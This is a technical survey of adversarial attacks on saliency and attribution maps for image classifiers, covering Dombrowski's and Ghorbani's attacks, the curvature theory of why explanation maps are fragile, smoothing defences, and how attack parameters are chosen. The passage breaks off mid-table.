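Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores of pixel $i$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over each map. A value of 1 means one map is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern. For one patch it is

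$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ stands for a mean, $\sigma^2$ for a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ for the covariance. The final value is the average over all patches, and identical pictures get 1. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. They have to suit the range of the scores: constants meant for pixel values between 0 and 1 would swamp scores of 0.00002, and any two maps would then appear almost identical.

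The measures can disagree. For example, the map $(0.325, 0.275, 0.225, 0.175)$ has the same pattern as the target $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ but half the contrast. Their Pearson correlation is 1. If the four pixels form one patch and the constants are negligible, their SSIM is only 0.8, because SSIM also depends on contrast.

### The experiments of 2019

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on VGG-16, a standard pre-trained image classifier, with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each attribution method. Each run used two photographs, one to alter and one to supply the target map. In one version of the paper, they describe the search as taking a few thousand steps, and in the version published at NeurIPS, a few hundred. The supplement lists 500 and 1,500 steps.

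Four of the six methods were the gradient map, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The fifth was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero as it passes the signal back through the activation functions. The sixth was pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from training images before it passes the signal back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero and averaged over 30 points, so one attack of 500 steps needed 15,000 sets of derivatives.

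For all six methods, the final maps closely resembled their targets. Correlations were mostly between about 0.7 and 0.9, and SSIM values between about 0.6 and 0.9. The mean squared errors were below about $10^{-9}$, but even a poor match can have an error that small, because the square of an average score is only $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

The correlations are better evidence, but the summary compares each target only with the map after the attack, not with the map before it. Two photographs with an object in the middle may have somewhat similar maps before any attack, so part of a correlation of 0.8 may not be due to the attack. Initial similarity can't explain the dog and cat example, in which the map visibly changes from one animal to the other for every method. The researchers also inspected the results by eye and released all of them for others to check.

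The altered images had correlations above 0.99 with the originals, and mean squared errors mostly below 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical change of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about the size of Ghorbani's largest budget. This is an average, so individual pixels may have changed by more.

The predicted label stayed the same for every image. The median change in the output vector was around 0.001 for all six methods. No single probability can change by more than the whole vector does, so in a typical run a confidence of 95 per cent stayed between about 94.9 and 95.1 per cent.

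The attack on gradient maps worked about as well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have quite different designs. In a smaller check on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a VGG-16 network to about 92 per cent accuracy, attacked layer-wise relevance propagation, and illustrated the result with two images.

Other researchers have since got the attack to work. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) extended the released code to another variant of layer-wise relevance propagation and applied it to 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, with targets from random images of other classes. The altered maps again looked like the targets. The researchers then separated the part of each map that came from the directions in the network's internal activations most relevant to the prediction. This part mostly resembled the original map, while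 the target tended to appear in the remainder. This suggests that the attack has its largest effect on the less important part of the network's computation, at least for this class and method.

Gan and colleagues attacked layer-wise relevance propagation on 100 ImageNet images with their own version of the loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final maps differed from their targets by 0.034 per pixel on average. The difference rose to about 0.065 when they computed the maps by sampling noisy copies of the image and averaging the scores near the median. It was nearly as large when the attacker optimised against this defence.

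### How it differs from the target-region attack

The first reviewer at NeurIPS objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced a targeted attack, and doubted that the paper was original enough to publish. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted the distinction between the two attacks and adjusted the score.

The target-region attack, which Ghorbani and colleagues call targeted, raises only the total share of attribution inside a region. If the region has four pixels, shares of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 count the same as four shares of 0.1. The attacker can move attribution onto a patch of sky but cannot specify a cat-shaped pattern there. The manipulate attack sets a desired score for every pixel. An attacker could use it to imitate the target-region attack by choosing a target map that is bright in one region and dark elsewhere, but the target-region attack cannot reproduce a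 detailed map.

That control makes the attack harder, because the map term penalises every deviation from the target map. Someone who only wants to draw a physician's attention away from a tumour doesn't need an exact score for each background pixel. The target-region attack can succeed with many more maps, since it only requires enough attribution in the right place.

The attacks also differ in what they keep constant. Ghorbani and colleagues preserve the label but let the confidence change. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, such attacks often change the output significantly, which makes it unclear what the new map means. If a small change to the image lowers the network's confidence from 95 to 40 per cent, the pixels responsible for the fall matter, and a map that highlights them may be accurate. An attack that holds the whole output vector nearly constant rules out that explanation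 for the new map. It also confines the search to images with almost the same output. These images form a surface, and Dombrowski and colleagues' theory of why maps are so easy to change starts from its shape.

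## Why a small change to the image can change the map

A gradient map consists of first derivatives of the class score, so how fast the map changes with the image depends on the second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues use these second derivatives directly to explain the attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues instead use how sharply the surface formed by all images with the same output bends.

### The Hessian

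The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per pixel value:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient map changes by roughly the Hessian times that change:

$$\nabla S_c(x + \delta) - \nabla S_c(x) \approx H\delta$$

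In a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, every entry of $H$ is zero. The gradient map is $w$ for every image, so an attacker cannot change the map by changing the image.

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections, which computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, gives an idea of how good the approximation is. With softplus and $\beta = 50$, the Hessian at $(0.51, 0.49)$ is

$$H = 9.83 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

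Lowering the first pixel and raising the second by 0.02 each should therefore move the map from $(0.73, 0.27)$ to about $(0.34, 0.66)$. It actually moves to $(0.27, 0.73)$. The calculation underestimates the change because the second derivatives grow on the way, from 9.83 to 12.5 at $(0.50, 0.50)$.

With ReLU the Hessian is zero except at the kink, so the approximation misses the flip in the map completely.

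The Hessian vanishes only for the raw class score, though. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compute maps from the logarithm of the class probability. Between kinks, the gradient of that quantity is

$$\nabla \log p_c = w_c - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $w_j$ is the gradient of its score. When the probabilities shift, the mixture shifts too, and the map changes smoothly even in a ReLU network. Mehrpanah and colleagues can therefore attack such maps without swapping in softplus.

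### Why more pixels make the problem worse

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the effect grows with the number of pixels. They use a model with one weight per pixel value followed by a curved function $g$, so that $S(x) = g(w^\top x)$. The score of each pixel then changes, relative to its size, by

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} \; w^\top \delta$$

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ maximizes $w^\top\delta$ by choosing $\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. Each pixel then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the total, so $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

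Suppose $w$ has length 1 and is spread evenly over $d$ pixel values. Then $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting the three colours separately, so $\|w\|_1$ is about 55. For a 224 × 224 image it is about 388, so the same invisible change per pixel has seven times the effect. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and $w^\top\delta$ would typically be about $\epsilon$ at either size.

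The argument holds only if the length of $w$ stays fixed as images get larger. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this assumption by citing how people preprocess data and penalise large weights in training. The weights also have to spread over the extra pixels. If the model relied on the same few pixels at every resolution, changing the others would not help the attacker.

A more serious gap is that the argument gives no reason for attribution to move from one pixel to another, only for the gradient to change more in larger images. The right-hand side of the formula does not depend on $i$, so the relative change is the same for every pixel. The whole map gets stronger or weaker, and after normalisation it is exactly what it was before, so no top-k attack could succeed against this model.

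For that, the network needs at least two neurons. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues consider a two-layer network whose gradient is

$$\nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g'(w_j^\top x) \, w_j$$

Each hidden neuron $j$ contributes its own pattern of pixels, $w_j$, with a strength that depends on the image. A change to the image can strengthen one pattern and weaken another, which changes the attribution.

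### Changing the map but not the prediction

In the one-neuron model, the change that most affects the gradient also most affects the score, so an attacker couldn't alter one without altering the other. In the two-layer network, these are different changes, so an attacker can alter the gradient without altering the score.

Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the patterns $w_j$ are perpendicular to each other. The score then rises fastest in a direction that mixes all the patterns, while the gradient changes fastest along a single pattern, the one with the largest $|v_j \, g''(w_j^\top x)| \, \|w_j\|^2$. If 100 neurons contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between the two directions is 84 degrees.

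They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a softplus version of their network, and found that the two directions were often nearly perpendicular. This is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. But it does show that the most damaging direction for the map has no special connection to the prediction, so an attacker can take a small step along it and hardly change the score. Only running the attack can show how many steps the attacker can take before the label changes.

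In the softplus version of the two-pixel network, the output at $(0.50, 0.50)$ rises fastest when both pixels get brighter, and the map changes fastest when one gets brighter and the other darker. These two directions are exactly perpendicular.

### The curvature of the surface of equal output

The manipulate attack moves the image almost along a surface of equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point, just as the steepest way uphill on a hiking map is at right angles to the contour line. The uphill direction stays the same along a straight contour, but where the contour bends sharply around a ridge, a few steps are enough to change it.

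Dombrowski and colleagues make this precise for the gradient scaled to length 1:

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output for the predicted class. The principal curvatures of the surface measure how fast $n$ turns per unit of distance in the surface's main directions of bending. On a sphere of radius $r$, they are all $1/r$ in size. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface in a softplus network,

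$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta \, C \, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look identical may still be far apart along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient can get.

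The proof first bounds the second derivative of softplus by a fixed multiple of $\beta$. By the chain rule, the network's Hessian is then at most $\beta$ times a number that depends on the sizes of the weights. The curvature of the surface equals the second derivatives along it divided by the length of the gradient, so the gradient must not shrink to zero. Finally, the proof adds up how much the gradient turns along the shortest path.

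For the two-pixel network with ReLU, the images with an output of 0.51 form a right-angled corner. Softplus rounds the corner into a curve whose largest curvature is $0.71\beta$. The table shows the attack from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$, two images with the same output.

| $\beta$ | Map before | Map after | Largest curvature | Bound on the change in $n$ | Actual change in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
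| 1 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.71 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 7.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 35 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | infinite | none | 1.41 |

At $\beta = 1$ the map hardly changes and the bound is almost exact, but the pixels swap ranks. The theorem limits how far the scores can move but doesn't guarantee that their order stays the same. Smoothing has brought the two scores so close together that a change of 0.01 reverses them. With $k = 1$, the top-k intersection would be 0 in every row of the table.

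Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the Hessian and the curvature as equivalent up to normalisation. But the one-neuron model $g(w^\top x)$ has flat surfaces of equal output, and so zero curvature, although its Hessian is not zero. The Hessian there changes only the gradient's length, not its direction, so the normalised map cannot change. Curvature is therefore the better guide to whether attribution moves between pixels.

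An actual attack changes the output slightly, so the altered image is never exactly on the original surface. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, remove this restriction. If the Hessian's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, never exceeds $H^*$, then along any path from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(\tilde{x})\| \le H^* \times \text{length of the path}$$

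For a fully connected softplus network, a value for $H^*$ can be calculated from the weights and the largest second derivative of softplus, which is $\beta/4$. The value for $H^*$ grows without limit as $\beta$ grows. For ReLU, treating the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at zero gives a bound that depends only on the weights.

All of these results are upper bounds on how much the map can change, so a network with a high bound could still have very stable maps. Ghorbani and colleagues, who sketch a similar bound based on the network's weights, warn that such bounds are rarely tight in practice. Reducing the curvature and repeating the attack gives better evidence that curvature matters.

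### Smoothing the map

Since the bound shrinks with $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map with a small $\beta$, which they call $\beta$-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the map comes from a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus instead of ReLU. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well.

On images that had already been manipulated, lowering $\beta$ made the smoothed map look less like the attacker's target and more like the original map. An attacker who knew about the defence would attack the smoothed maps directly. When this was tested with $\beta = 0.8$, the resulting maps were further from the target than those from attacks on unsmoothed maps for all six attribution methods, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. Most of these attacks ran for only 500 steps, compared with 1,500 on the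 unsmoothed maps, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the shorter search.

The drawback of $\beta$-smoothing is that the map comes from a different network, which may behave quite differently from the original when $\beta$ is small. In an extreme case, Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed the activations of a trained ResNet-50 image classifier on a dataset with ten classes. Its maps became almost impossible to change, but its accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A user of $\beta$-smoothing would not notice such a collapse, because the smoothed network supplies only the maps and the original network would still make the predictions.

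SmoothGrad has a similar effect by averaging over noisy copies of the image. For a single neuron, $\mathrm{relu}(w^\top x)$, the connection is easy to see. The gradient is $w$ if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Averaged over noisy copies, it is $w$ times the share of copies in which the neuron is active. That share changes gradually as the image changes, while the gradient itself jumps. If the noise $\eta$ comes from a logistic distribution, whose density is bell-shaped like the normal one, the share follows exactly the slope of softplus:

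$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla \, \mathrm{relu}\big(w^\top (x - \eta)\big)\big] = \nabla \, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}\big(w^\top x\big)$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. In their proof, Dombrowski and colleagues give each pixel its own logistic noise and then assume that the combined noise in the direction of $w$ is also logistic, which is not true in general. The error is small because a sum over many pixels is close to normal, and the normal and logistic curves are similar. For deeper networks, they have no proof but observe that the two kinds of map look similar.

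Wang and colleagues found a route that works for networks of any depth. Averaging the gradients over normally distributed noise gives the same result as blurring the network's output first and then taking the gradient. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the ordinary gradient map of a blurred network, and the blurring removes the kinks. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the Hessian of the blurred network is at most $2F/\sigma^2$, so

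$$\|\hat{M}_c(x) - \hat{M}_c(\tilde{x})\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2} \, \|x - \tilde{x}\|$$

Doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof doesn't require differentiating the original network, so it holds for ReLU networks. It does require a bounded output, so it applies to class probabilities but usually not to the raw scores of a ReLU network.

The formula is useful for showing how the bound depends on the noise, but at realistic perturbation budgets the bound guarantees nothing new. Take a class probability, so that $F = 1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12, which gives a bound of about 2,400 on the change in the map. But blurring with that much noise already keeps the gradient shorter than 8, so two such maps can never differ by more than 16.

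In the two-pixel network, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives $(0.56, 0.44)$ before the attack and $(0.44, 0.56)$ after it. As with $\beta$-smoothing, the scores change much less than with the plain gradient map, but the order of the two pixels still flips.

Integrated Gradients averages as well, along the path from the baseline. For a single neuron, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) contains a bound on how much its map can change:

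$$\Big( \sup|g'| \, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup|g''| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x - x'\| \Big) \, \|\tilde{x} - x\|$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $g$ is the activation function. The factor of 1/2 arises because the attacker cannot move the baseline. That may also be why Integrated Gradients was harder to attack, though a result for one neuron can't establish the reason in a deep network.

The explanation so far applies to maps made from gradients. Some maps for vision transformers instead use the network's attention weights, which set how much each image patch influences the others. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the limit on how much these maps can change depends on how concentrated the attention can become, and that reducing curvature does not reliably make them more stable.

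### A bound that does not hold

Wang and colleagues also try to limit the gradient map's instability using a simpler property, the network's Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. According to their Theorem 1, if the network has Lipschitz constant $L$ near an image, the gradient map's Lipschitz constant there, $\lambda$, is at most proportional to $L$. This would mean that a network whose output changes slowly also has a map that changes slowly.

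The proof doesn't get that far. No gradient in the neighbourhood is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. Dividing by the distance between the images gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}$$

where $x^*$ is the nearby image at which the map changes most for its distance. Wang and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ is proportional to $L$, but the distance in the denominator is not a constant. It can be as small as you like, and the right-hand side then becomes as large as you like.

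The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is an example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ between $(0.5001, 0.4999)$ and $(0.4999, 0.5001)$. The size of that change is 5,000 times the distance between the two points. This ratio grows without limit as the points approach each other from opposite sides of the diagonal, so no finite $\lambda$ can bound it.

The softplus version fails in the same way, even though it has the continuous derivatives that the proof's lemma requires and $\max$ lacks. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every $\beta$, but its gradient can change at a rate of up to $\beta/2$, which is 500 at $\beta = 1000$.

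The limit of $2L$ on the total change in the gradient still holds, but limiting the rate of change requires an assumption about the gradient itself. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a Lipschitz condition on the model and another on its gradient as separate assumptions. Wang and colleagues' own Theorem 3 also uses the right quantity, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value, and they derive their method of training networks to have stable maps from this result.

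Their claim that enough noise makes SmoothGrad more robust than the gradient map loses part of its support because they compare the bound $2F/\sigma^2$ with the faulty one. Even if both bounds were correct, a smaller upper bound for SmoothGrad would not prove that its maps change less, which has to be shown by experiments.

### Is the method fragile, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues say their attacks do not break the attribution methods. The gradient map is correct both before and after the attack. If the two maps are very different, they argue, it is because the network itself is fragile.

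The two-pixel network supports the first part of this, since its output responds to a different pixel after the attack. But "fragile" is an odd word for this network, because it computes the maximum exactly and its output never changes by more than the largest change to a pixel. The attack would cause no problem for someone who used only the predictions.

The choice of explanation method also matters. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the range of pixel values. The network's accuracy fell only mildly. Gradient maps from before and after the noise had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods were tested on the same network at the same noise level, so the network can't be the only reason the maps change.

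Stability alone does not make a method good, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable. Dombrowski and colleagues mention earlier tests in which some methods produced attractive maps that hardly depended on the network.

Ghorbani and colleagues' defence shows that the gradient map computes what it is meant to, but a physician who wants to know which part of the tissue led to the diagnosis needs more than a derivative, which only measures how the output responds to very small changes in each pixel. At $(0.51, 0.49)$, the gradient map gives the second pixel a score of 0. Brightening that pixel by 0.01 leaves the output at 0.51, but brightening it by 0.03 raises the output to 0.52. The map is right for increases of up to 0.02 and wrong beyond that, and the physician can't see this limit in the heatmap.

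## Setting the perturbation budget and the other parameters

Running one of these attacks requires choosing how much each pixel may change, how many pixels count as the top k, how long to search, and what counts as an unchanged prediction. These choices can affect the result as much as the network does. An explanation map may look stable only because the search stopped early, or fragile because the budget allowed visible changes to the image.

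### The limit on each pixel

Ghorbani and colleagues limit how much any single pixel value can change. A limit on the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, would let an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels and leave visible specks. A limit per pixel value prevents that, but it allows a larger total change in a larger image. With a limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the largest possible Euclidean distance, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

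Some papers give limits on the 0–255 scale and others on the 0–1 scale. Dividing by 255 converts the first to the second.

| Limit on 0–255 | Limit on 0–1 | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | Wang and colleagues, all datasets |
| 4 | 0.016 | Wang and colleagues, all datasets |
| 8 | 0.031 (8/255) | Wang and colleagues; Ghorbani and colleagues; GTSRB and Flower |
| 16 | 0.063 | Wang and colleagues, all datasets |
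| 25.5 | 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST |
| 76.5 | 0.3 | MNIST |

The perturbation limits for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of flowers) come from *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023).

Setting the perturbation limit on a different scale from the pixel values ruins an experiment. A limit of 8 has no effect on images with values from 0 to 1. On images with values from 0 to 255, a limit of 0.3 is so small that rounding to whole numbers would erase the change.

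The MNIST limit is nearly ten times the usual limit for photographs. It lets the attacker turn a black background dark grey, which anyone would notice, though the digit stays readable. Results on MNIST therefore measure how stable the maps are under a visible change.

The perturbation budget alone doesn't determine how severe a test is. When Kamath and colleagues added or subtracted the full budget at random, Integrated Gradients kept 75 per cent of its top 100 pixels on MNIST but only 54 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, where the budget was a third as large. On GTSRB and Flower it kept 82 per cent of the top pixels.

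### Attacking without a fixed limit

The original manipulate attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues report both the distance from the target map and the distance from the original image. Neither distance means much alone, because a slightly better match to the target may simply result from a larger change to the image.

Their image errors are also hard to convert into a budget. Changing every pixel value by 8 gives the same mean squared error as changing one value in sixteen by 32, but only the first stays within a per-value limit of 8.

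A hard limit avoids these problems, but it makes a failed attack ambiguous. There may be no image within the limit with the desired map, or the search may have missed it.

### How many pixels to attack

Wang and colleagues set k to 20 for CIFAR-10, 80 for their 64 × 64 flower photographs and 1,000 for ImageNet, so that k is always about 2 per cent of the pixels. Other researchers let the share vary widely.

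| Experiment | Pixels per image | k in the attack | Share of pixels | Step size (0–255) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet | about 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 300 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 300 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 20 | 2% | not stated | 50 |
| Wang and colleagues, Flower | 4,096 | 80 | 2% | not stated | 50 |
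| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 2% | not stated | 50 |
| Kamath and colleagues, MNIST | 784 | 200 | 26% | 2.55 | 100, three times |
| Kamath and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 100 | 13% | 2.55 | 100, three times |
| Kamath and colleagues, GTSRB | 1,024 | 100 | 10% | 1 | 50, three times |
| Kamath and colleagues, Flower | 16,384 | 1,000 | 6% | 1 | 100, three times |
| Kamath and colleagues, ImageNet | 51,529 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 100, three times |

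The two Flower datasets are different collections with different image sizes, so their results are not directly comparable.

A larger k relative to the number of pixels raises the overlap that two unrelated maps have by chance, and it also changes the attacker's task. A handwritten digit usually covers fewer than 200 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0, so the top 200 pixels usually hold all the attribution before the attack. The attacker can then lower their share of the attribution only by brightening the background.

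The attack and the evaluation can use different values of k. On MNIST, Kamath and colleagues attack the top 200 pixels but count how many of the top 100 remain after the attack. The attack could lower the top 200's share of attribution by taking it only from the weaker half, which would leave the top 100 unchanged.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size and the number of steps together determine whether the attack can reach the limit of its perturbation budget. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in 30 of the 100 steps on MNIST and 8 of the 50 steps on GTSRB, so both searches have more than enough steps.

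Large steps make the search coarse. Because the top-k attack moves each value by a fixed amount, a step of 1 and a limit of 2 allow only five values per pixel, from 2 below the original to 2 above it. A step of 0.5 allows nine. Very small steps can keep pixels from reaching the limit. With 50 steps of 0.1, no pixel value could change by more than 5, so raising the limit from 8 to 16 would make no difference.

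Kamath and colleagues apply each attack three times. This helps only if the runs start from different points, since otherwise they would all take the same steps. Kamath's team took most of their settings from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), who trained networks to have stable Integrated Gradients maps in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. For ImageNet they cite Ghorbani's team but use 100 steps of size 1, while the original paper used 300 steps of size 0.5. So two results for "the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues" can come from searches of different lengths.

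The manipulate attack has a learning rate instead of a fixed step. Dombrowski and colleagues used rates from 0.0002 for layer-wise relevance propagation to 0.005 for Integrated Gradients. In plain gradient descent, multiplying both weights in the loss by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten.

### How the 2020 benchmark adapted both attacks

Wang and colleagues implemented both attacks by adapting code from Ghorbani's team. They ran each attack for 50 steps at the same four perturbation limits, using 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and Flower and 1,000 from ImageNet. For methods that average 50 gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, 50 steps require 2,500 sets of derivatives per image at each limit, compared with 30,000 in the original top-k attack.

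This cut the top-k attack to a sixth of its original length. The manipulate attack shrank much more, from 1,500 steps to 50 for most methods and from 500 to 50 for Integrated Gradients. Step counts are an imperfect comparison, because a search with fixed-size steps may move faster than gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues do not state which kind their manipulate attack uses. Still, if their version does little damage, the short search may be the reason.

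They kept the original ImageNet weights for the map and output terms on every dataset, although Dombrowski and colleagues had used smaller weights on CIFAR-10. The map weight is 100,000 times the output weight in both sets, so the balance between the two terms is the same. If the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, the absolute size of the weights makes no difference.

In the results, "saliency map" means the gradient multiplied by the input rather than the gradient alone. SmoothGrad is also multiplied by the input.

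Wang and colleagues do not give the target maps for the manipulate attack in the paper or its supplement. They may have used maps of other images, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. But in the paper's general definition of an attack, the attacker only minimises the similarity between the maps before and after the change, with no target map. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper understood the attack in its example to maximise the distance from the original map, and suggested aiming for a simple picture, such as a large plus sign, instead.

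The difference affects how to read the results, because all their measures compare the new map with the original rather than with a target. If the target came from a similar photograph, an attack that reproduced it perfectly could still score as weak, because the new map would resemble the old one. If there was no target, the attack was closer to a top-k attack with an output penalty, and the results do not show how well an attacker can produce a chosen map.

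### What counts as the same prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues keep the predicted label the same, while Dombrowski and colleagues keep the output vector nearly constant. An attacker can instead try to keep the predicted class's score similar and ignore the other classes.

Suppose a network gives an image raw scores of 8 for "dog", 5 for "wolf" and 4 for "fox". The table compares three altered images with the original.

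| Image | Raw scores (dog, wolf, fox) | Probabilities | Same label? | Similar probabilities? | Similar "dog" score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 5, 4 | 94%, 5%, 2% | | | |
| A | 5.1, 5, 4 | 45%, 40%, 15% | yes | no | no |
| B | 8, 7.5, 4 | 62%, 37%, 1% | yes | no | yes |
| C | 11, 8, 7 | 94%, 5%, 2% | yes | yes | no |

Requiring only the same label is the weakest condition, and it accepts A, B and C. The other two conditions give different results for B and C because a class's probability depends on how far its score is above the other classes' scores. The "dog" score can stay the same while the network becomes much less confident, and it can rise by 3 without changing the confidence if the other scores also rise by 3.

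The label condition allows large changes in confidence, but an attack need not cause them. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks on ImageNet did not significantly change the confidence, but they give no figure. This conflicts with Dombrowski and colleagues' remark that such attacks often change the output significantly. Reporting the change in confidence with each result would show which description fits a given experiment.

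The top-k attack's condition is also stricter, because it rules out any perturbation that changes the predicted label. The manipulate attack can allow a small change in the output if this brings the explanation map closer to the target.

### Judging similarity by the network's score

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the usual tests because they treat two images as similar when the pixels are close, even if the network responds to them very differently. A changed map may then reflect a poorly trained network and not a weakness of the attribution method. In their definition, an image $\tilde{x}$ is similar to $x$ if

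$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness or OSR, is the average distance between the maps of $x$ and of such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \big[ \| I(x) - I(\tilde{x}) \|_2 \big]$$

A lower value means a more stable map.

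They argue that random noise is a poor source of similar images. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value changed the label in about half the cases, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85 per cent. That image was probably unusual, or the network unusually sensitive, since Dombrowski's team found in 2020 that noise of a similar strength reduced accuracy only mildly over the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The top-k attack also discards images whose label changes, so its results don't include them.

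Kiourti and colleagues generate their images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. They train a new GAN for every image they test, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the real examples. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. The generator's loss also includes a term for keeping the label and a term for the score:

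$$L_y = \max\big(0,\; \delta - (F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

This formula does not enforce what the definition requires. With $\delta = 5$, the value Kiourti and colleagues use in their experiments, the term equals 5 when an image keeps its original score and falls to 0 once the score has dropped by 5. It therefore pushes the score down by at least 5. Because the term stays at 0 for larger drops, only the other parts of the loss can prevent them. Kiourti and colleagues do describe the images they show as staying within 5 of the original score.

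Even a drop of 5 in the score is large. If the other scores stay the same, it reduces a confidence of 99.9 per cent to 87 per cent, and one of 99.3 per cent to about 49 per cent. The manipulate attack changed the output vector by only about 0.001 in a typical run, so it better follows the principle that similar images should have similar outputs.

### Well-trained and badly trained networks

Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on two networks per dataset, one fully trained and one that they stopped after one or two passes through the training data.

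| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
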